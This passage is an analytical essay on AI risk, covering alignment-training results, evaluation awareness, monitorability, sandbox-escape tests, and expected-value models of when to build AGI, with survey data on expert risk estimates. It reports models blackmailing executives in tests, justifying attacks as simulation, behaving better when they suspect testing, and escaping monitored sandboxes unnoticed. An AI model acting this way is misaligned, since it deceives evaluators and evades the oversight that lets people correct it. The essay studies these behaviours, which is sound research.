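Developers have had some success in training models to behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. After this training, the models' own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped.

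Training the models on cases like those in the test was less effective, improving their scores on that test but not on separate audits. A developer who trains a model not to blackmail executives may therefore prevent the blackmail without changing the model's other behavior. The success of the broader training suggests that teaching a model the reasons behind the right answers can improve its behavior in new situations, even where teaching it only the answers doesn't.

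Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. This may partly explain why its newer models did better when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the original behaviour, so it can't be sure the behaviour is gone.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, which found that one kind of training generalized and another didn't. But Kutasov and colleagues tested older models on a limited set of situations. Results were also uneven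 for GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, which had fewer warnings in routine coding but more simulated attacks on outsiders.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test of Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This doesn't mean the model was convinced that it was, but a model that usually considers the possibility has an opportunity to adjust its behaviour.

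Suppose a model faces 1,000 test scenarios. It treats 960 of them as likely tests and behaves perfectly in those, but it misbehaves in half of the other 40. Its overall failure rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the rate would be 50% in real work that it didn't treat as a likely test. Another model might fail 2% of the time whether or not it treated a scenario as a likely test. Both models would get the same score, but only the second model's score would be a reliable guide to its behavior in real work.

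In 2025, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify attacks that it might otherwise have refused, so researchers can't correct for suspicion simply by raising every failure rate.

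Anthropic can partly measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested by examining its internal activity. In 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company's report gives little idea of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Researchers can investigate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse, and a similar experiment with Opus 4.7 produced a larger increase in deception.

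Good results therefore lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because the same excuse accompanied real attacks in the Mythos 5 incident.

Developers can also monitor models during real work, which avoids the problem of artificial tests but is becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One such property is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier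 models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing.

AISI also asked models to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same there, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in that sandbox. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure of 3.1%, because AISI measured what the model could do when asked, whereas Anthropic measured how often it crossed the boundary on its own initiative. The model had become less inclined to escape but better at it, so people now rely more on it behaving well.

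### What more capable systems might do

Today's models mostly do what people ask, and serious misconduct is rare. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed (TechSpot), or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million similar runs would include about 43 such runs. Ordinary use is much less risky than a hacking exercise without safeguards, but companies run far more than a million tasks. Tests of normal size can't detect failures this rare. A model that passed 1,800 independent scenarios without a failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as one in 600.

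Larger tests would narrow that range for present models but wouldn't reveal much about far more capable systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. MIRI's objection also applies, because no test gives a model a real chance to take over. The incidents can't prove Amodei's side right either, since agents that cheat on an impossible test may become more reliable once developers stop rewarding the cheating.

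People who fear a loss of control should become less worried if misconduct kept falling over several generations of more capable models, on tests that outsiders designed after training had finished. The improvement would need to hold when researchers suppressed a model's suspicion of being tested, and agents would need to stop when told to, even when a long task was nearly finished. It would be even more reassuring to have a method of reading a model's goals from its internal activity that reliably found goals researchers had secretly planted, because MIRI claims that good behaviour may hide bad goals.

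Kaplan's side should worry more if a serious incident occurs in a product with its normal safeguards on and its limits clearly stated, because negligence would then explain much less. Evidence that a model had a goal nobody assigned would be a stronger reason to worry, especially if the model pursued that goal across unrelated tasks or sabotaged its own retraining to protect it.

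## How much risk the benefits would justify

No test can yet show how likely a far more capable system is to escape human control, but companies and governments still have to decide whether to build one. Someone can think that AGI will probably turn out very well and still object to building it now. Comparing the expected value of each option helps explain why. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

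### Building now or waiting ten years

Suppose that building AGI today has a 90% chance of great benefit and a 10% chance of permanent loss, and that ten years of safety research would halve the risk to 5%. Suppose also that a year of life as it is now is worth 1, a year after AGI succeeds is worth 2, and a year after a permanent loss is worth 0. Over the next 100 years, building now has an expected value of 180, which is 90% of 200. Waiting has an expected value of 181, with 10 from the ten ordinary years and 171 from a 95% chance of 90 better ones. Never building AGI is worth 100. Anyone who accepts these numbers should want AGI and expect it to go well, but should slightly prefer to wait.

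The answer changes with the number of years people care about and with how much safer the wait makes AGI.

| Years counted | Build now | Wait, and the risk falls to 5% | Wait, and the risk falls only to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| 100 | 180 | 181 | 174 |
| 500 | 900 | 941 | 902 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,891 | 1,812 |

If the wait halves the risk, it becomes worthwhile once people count more than 90 years of the future. If it removes only one percentage point, they have to count more than 410. Waiting does better over long periods because it gives up ten years of benefits however long the future is, while a permanent loss would take away the whole future. Greater benefits have a limited effect on this. If life after AGI were ten times as good as now, halving the risk would justify waiting once people count more than 170 years, and no benefit could raise that threshold above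 190.

Waiting is also dangerous, because a war, an engineered pandemic or a reckless rival's AGI could do permanent damage in the meantime. If the chance of such damage over the ten years were above about 5.3%, building now would be better over any period.

People who wait can also use what they learn. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the planned design is certain to fail and a 90% chance that it is safe, and that ten years of research would reveal which. People who waited could refuse to build the bad design, while people who had already built it would find out too late. Over 100 years, those who waited would have a 90% chance of 190 and a 10% chance of 100, an average of 181 again, even though the research made nothing safer.

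### Jones's model of growth and extinction

These calculations treat the benefit as fixed, but the value of extra income depends on how rich people already are. The Stanford economist Charles Jones builds his model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) around this point. Using AI for T years makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each of those years also carries a risk d of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−dT). People choose T to maximise e^(−dT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, they get from consuming c, and death has a utility of zero.

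People should stop using AI when the risk of one more year outweighs the growth it would bring. This happens when u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/d, where g is the growth rate and d is the yearly risk. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, so people should keep using AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

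That level of income depends on how fast extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If consumption today is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years at 10% growth. With a 1% annual risk, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

Jones also tries a utility function that levels off, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Under this function, people today already have 6 of the 7 units of wellbeing that any income could give them. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, only 57% above today's level. Reaching that level takes about 4.5 years and carries an extinction risk of about 4%. Two people who agree about AI's growth and danger could therefore disagree about whether to accept a 4% or a 33% chance of extinction, only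 because they disagree about how much higher incomes improve wellbeing.

The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 2%, the right side of the condition is 5, already below 6, so even someone with logarithmic utility shouldn't use AI at all. At 1.5%, that person should stop after less than seven years. Jones says he chose 1% and 2% only for illustration and calls them "completely made up".

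Longer lives would justify much more risk than higher incomes would. In a second version of the model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. If utility levels off as income rises, the future without AI is worth 325 units per person. Growth of 10% a year raises this to 341.7, so people should accept a risk of at most 4.9%, because a 95.1% chance of 341.7 is worth 325. Even infinite income would raise it only to 350, which justifies a risk of 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the future would be worth 458, and people should accept a risk of up to 29%. An extra dollar means less to someone already rich, whereas an extra year of life brings a whole year of wellbeing. A lower risk of dying from cancer also directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI.

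*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that if extra income quickly becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, they should tolerate very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

This affects how to judge the people building AGI. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. If that meant extinction, no amount of money could justify the risk on Jones's more cautious assumptions, but the doubled lifespan that Amodei forecasts could, since even 25% is below Jones's limit of 29%. However, Jones's limits come from comparing using AI with never using it, and he notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. If ordinary medicine or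 narrower AI tools could lengthen lives too, AGI would add fewer years and justify less risk.

### Future generations and people now alive

Jones gives less weight to wellbeing the further in the future it comes. Nick Bostrom considered what follows if people count all future lives equally. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he estimated that if humanity could eventually settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, a ten-year delay that cut the risk by five percentage points would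 be easily justified.

Delaying AGI is an easy choice only if waiting lowers the total risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI, which falls as safety research advances, against other existential dangers, which add up every year. In the model, humanity should stop waiting when another year would add more risk than it removes. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to launch with a risk of a few percent.

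*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) looks instead at the interests of people already alive, and reaches a very different answer. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching at once with a risk x of killing everyone gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

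By his formula for the best launch date, people should launch immediately in the earlier example, where ten years of research halve a 10% risk. Each person now alive would then have a 90% chance of surviving to benefit. The formula assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, so about 22% would die during a ten-year wait. With the remaining 5% risk at launch, the chance of surviving to benefit would fall to 74%. If safety improved at this pace, waiting would be worthwhile only if the starting risk exceeded about 26%.

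This exaggerates the harm of short waits, because 60 million deaths a year is closer to one person in 130. At that rate, about 7% would die in ten years and 88% could expect to benefit, so waiting would be almost as good as launching now. The case for haste is therefore much weaker than the formula suggests for short waits, but it still holds for waits of several decades.

The two papers differ in whose lives are counted. If all future lives are included, the deaths during a ten-year delay are a terrible loss but a small part of the total, whereas if only people now alive are included, those who die lose centuries of life and the billions of years after them don't matter. Bostrom hasn't clearly changed his mind, because he wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian concerned with existing people should put more emphasis on speed, and in 2026 he says that he left the perspective that includes all future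 lives for later work.

Jones finds that as people give the future more weight, the risk they should accept for higher income alone falls towards zero. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, partly because every later generation lives longer too. That result assumes people can't get the longer lives by waiting. If they can, Bostrom's older argument for delay still applies.

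Counting only people now alive also has the disturbing consequence that a plan certain to kill 96% of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years would pass Bostrom's test. This follows because, as he says in a footnote, the risk in his model could stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. Jones admits to a similar problem in his own model, which treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, although many people would be more cautious about extinction. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reply defends the focus on existing people, but only as one part of a more plausible view, since people also want their children to do well and the world not to end.

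Olle Häggström, whose criticism of Amodei's 14-day waits appears above, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls such accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he would gain more from haste than most people, so self-interest alone doesn't explain his objection.

Bostrom's practical advice is more moderate than the 97% figure implies. He suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn fastest with the actual system to study. He thinks the pause should be shorter if the system passes safety tests and longer if it fails them. That plan works only if the tests are informative, which is harder to ensure when models often suspect they are being tested. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or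 into military programmes, or leave behind a global enforcement system that becomes totalitarian.

### What experts and the public expect

All these calculations need an estimate of the risk. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was, by 2100, to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. AI in the slow scenario is no more than a capable assistant, and the mathematical and software results of 2026 already exceed that. The rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best people at physical work, so the most relevant figure may be somewhere between the two.

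Forecasters thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was only 35%, yet the public is less hopeful about AI overall. In a survey a month earlier, reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Many experts are evidently optimistic about AI in general but also seriously fear a catastrophe.

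*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the same combination of views in an older and much larger survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but a majority also gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

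Experts also worry about harms other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three areas that concerned them most up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power, with 23.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert estimated that if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A probability of extinction doesn't include this kind of loss of democracy, which could also be permanent.

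### Why the probabilities are weakly grounded

Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero, the view of AI researcher Yann LeCun, to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Yoshua Bengio said 20% in 2023, and Carlsmith's premises implied about 5%. The 2025 survey found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, so skill at building models may not make someone good at judging this risk. But people who specialise in AI safety often chose the field because they already thought the danger was high.

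The answer can therefore depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the 2023 survey to the audience at a Harvard event. The audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, experts chosen because they were concerned gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while a group of sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

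The comparison depends even on which average is used. The researchers' median estimate of the risk in 2023 was 5%, close to the highest risk that faster growth would justify in Jones's cautious calculation. Their mean estimate was 16.2%, more than three times that limit.

Scientific American criticized the 2023 survey in an article headlined *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that it asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. The similar medians are good evidence against the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the result, but they don't show that the forecasts are accurate. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so forecasters have no record of successes and failures from which to calculate a rate, and nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to learn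 from it.

Shorter-term forecasts offer a partial check, and they suggest that forecasters have underestimated AI's progress. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before it closed. Underestimating AI's progress doesn't prove that forecasters have underestimated its danger, but the experts themselves put the chance of catastrophe five times higher if progress is rapid.

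The concerned and sceptical groups' risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 150, but in Jones's model doubling the yearly risk is enough to change the best choice from 40 years of AI to none. While the estimates are this uncertain, expected-value calculations can't settle how much risk the benefits would justify. They can still show which disagreements matter most, such as how much each year of research reduces the risk and whether people could extend their lives without AGI.

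### Consent to a risk borne by everyone

A patient who chooses risky surgery accepts the danger for herself, but a company that launches superintelligence would accept it for about eight billion people, most of whom have no say in what the company does. In *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. They would also receive an unusually large share of the profits and fame if superintelligence succeeded.

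People's interests conflict even if everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose success would add 20 years to each person's life. Someone with 5 years left would gain on average from any launch with a risk of death below 80%, because a 20% chance of living 25 years averages out to 5 years. Someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should therefore favor launching sooner. Jones also expects people in poor countries to accept more risk for higher incomes. Asking everyone for consent might therefore lead to less caution than critics of the AI companies expect, although the poor would have good reason to demand a guaranteed share of the benefits first.

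Unanimous consent is impossible, and a rule requiring it would forbid delaying AGI as well as building it, since some dying patients would never agree to wait. Societies impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them, for example by licensing airports and chemical plants, but they usually keep those risks very small and compensate the victims. Britain's safety regulator treats a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as the most an industrial site should normally impose on any member of the public. A 10% chance of extinction would expose each person to about as much risk as living at that limit for a thousand years, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

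A vote would be more legitimate than a decision by a company, but no existing electorate includes everyone at risk. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out the other 96%, along with children and future generations. An agreement among many governments would represent far more people, though some governments don't answer to their own citizens.

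If a majority chose to delay launching AGI, some patients would die in the meantime, but the survivors could vote again, which nobody could do after a failed launch.
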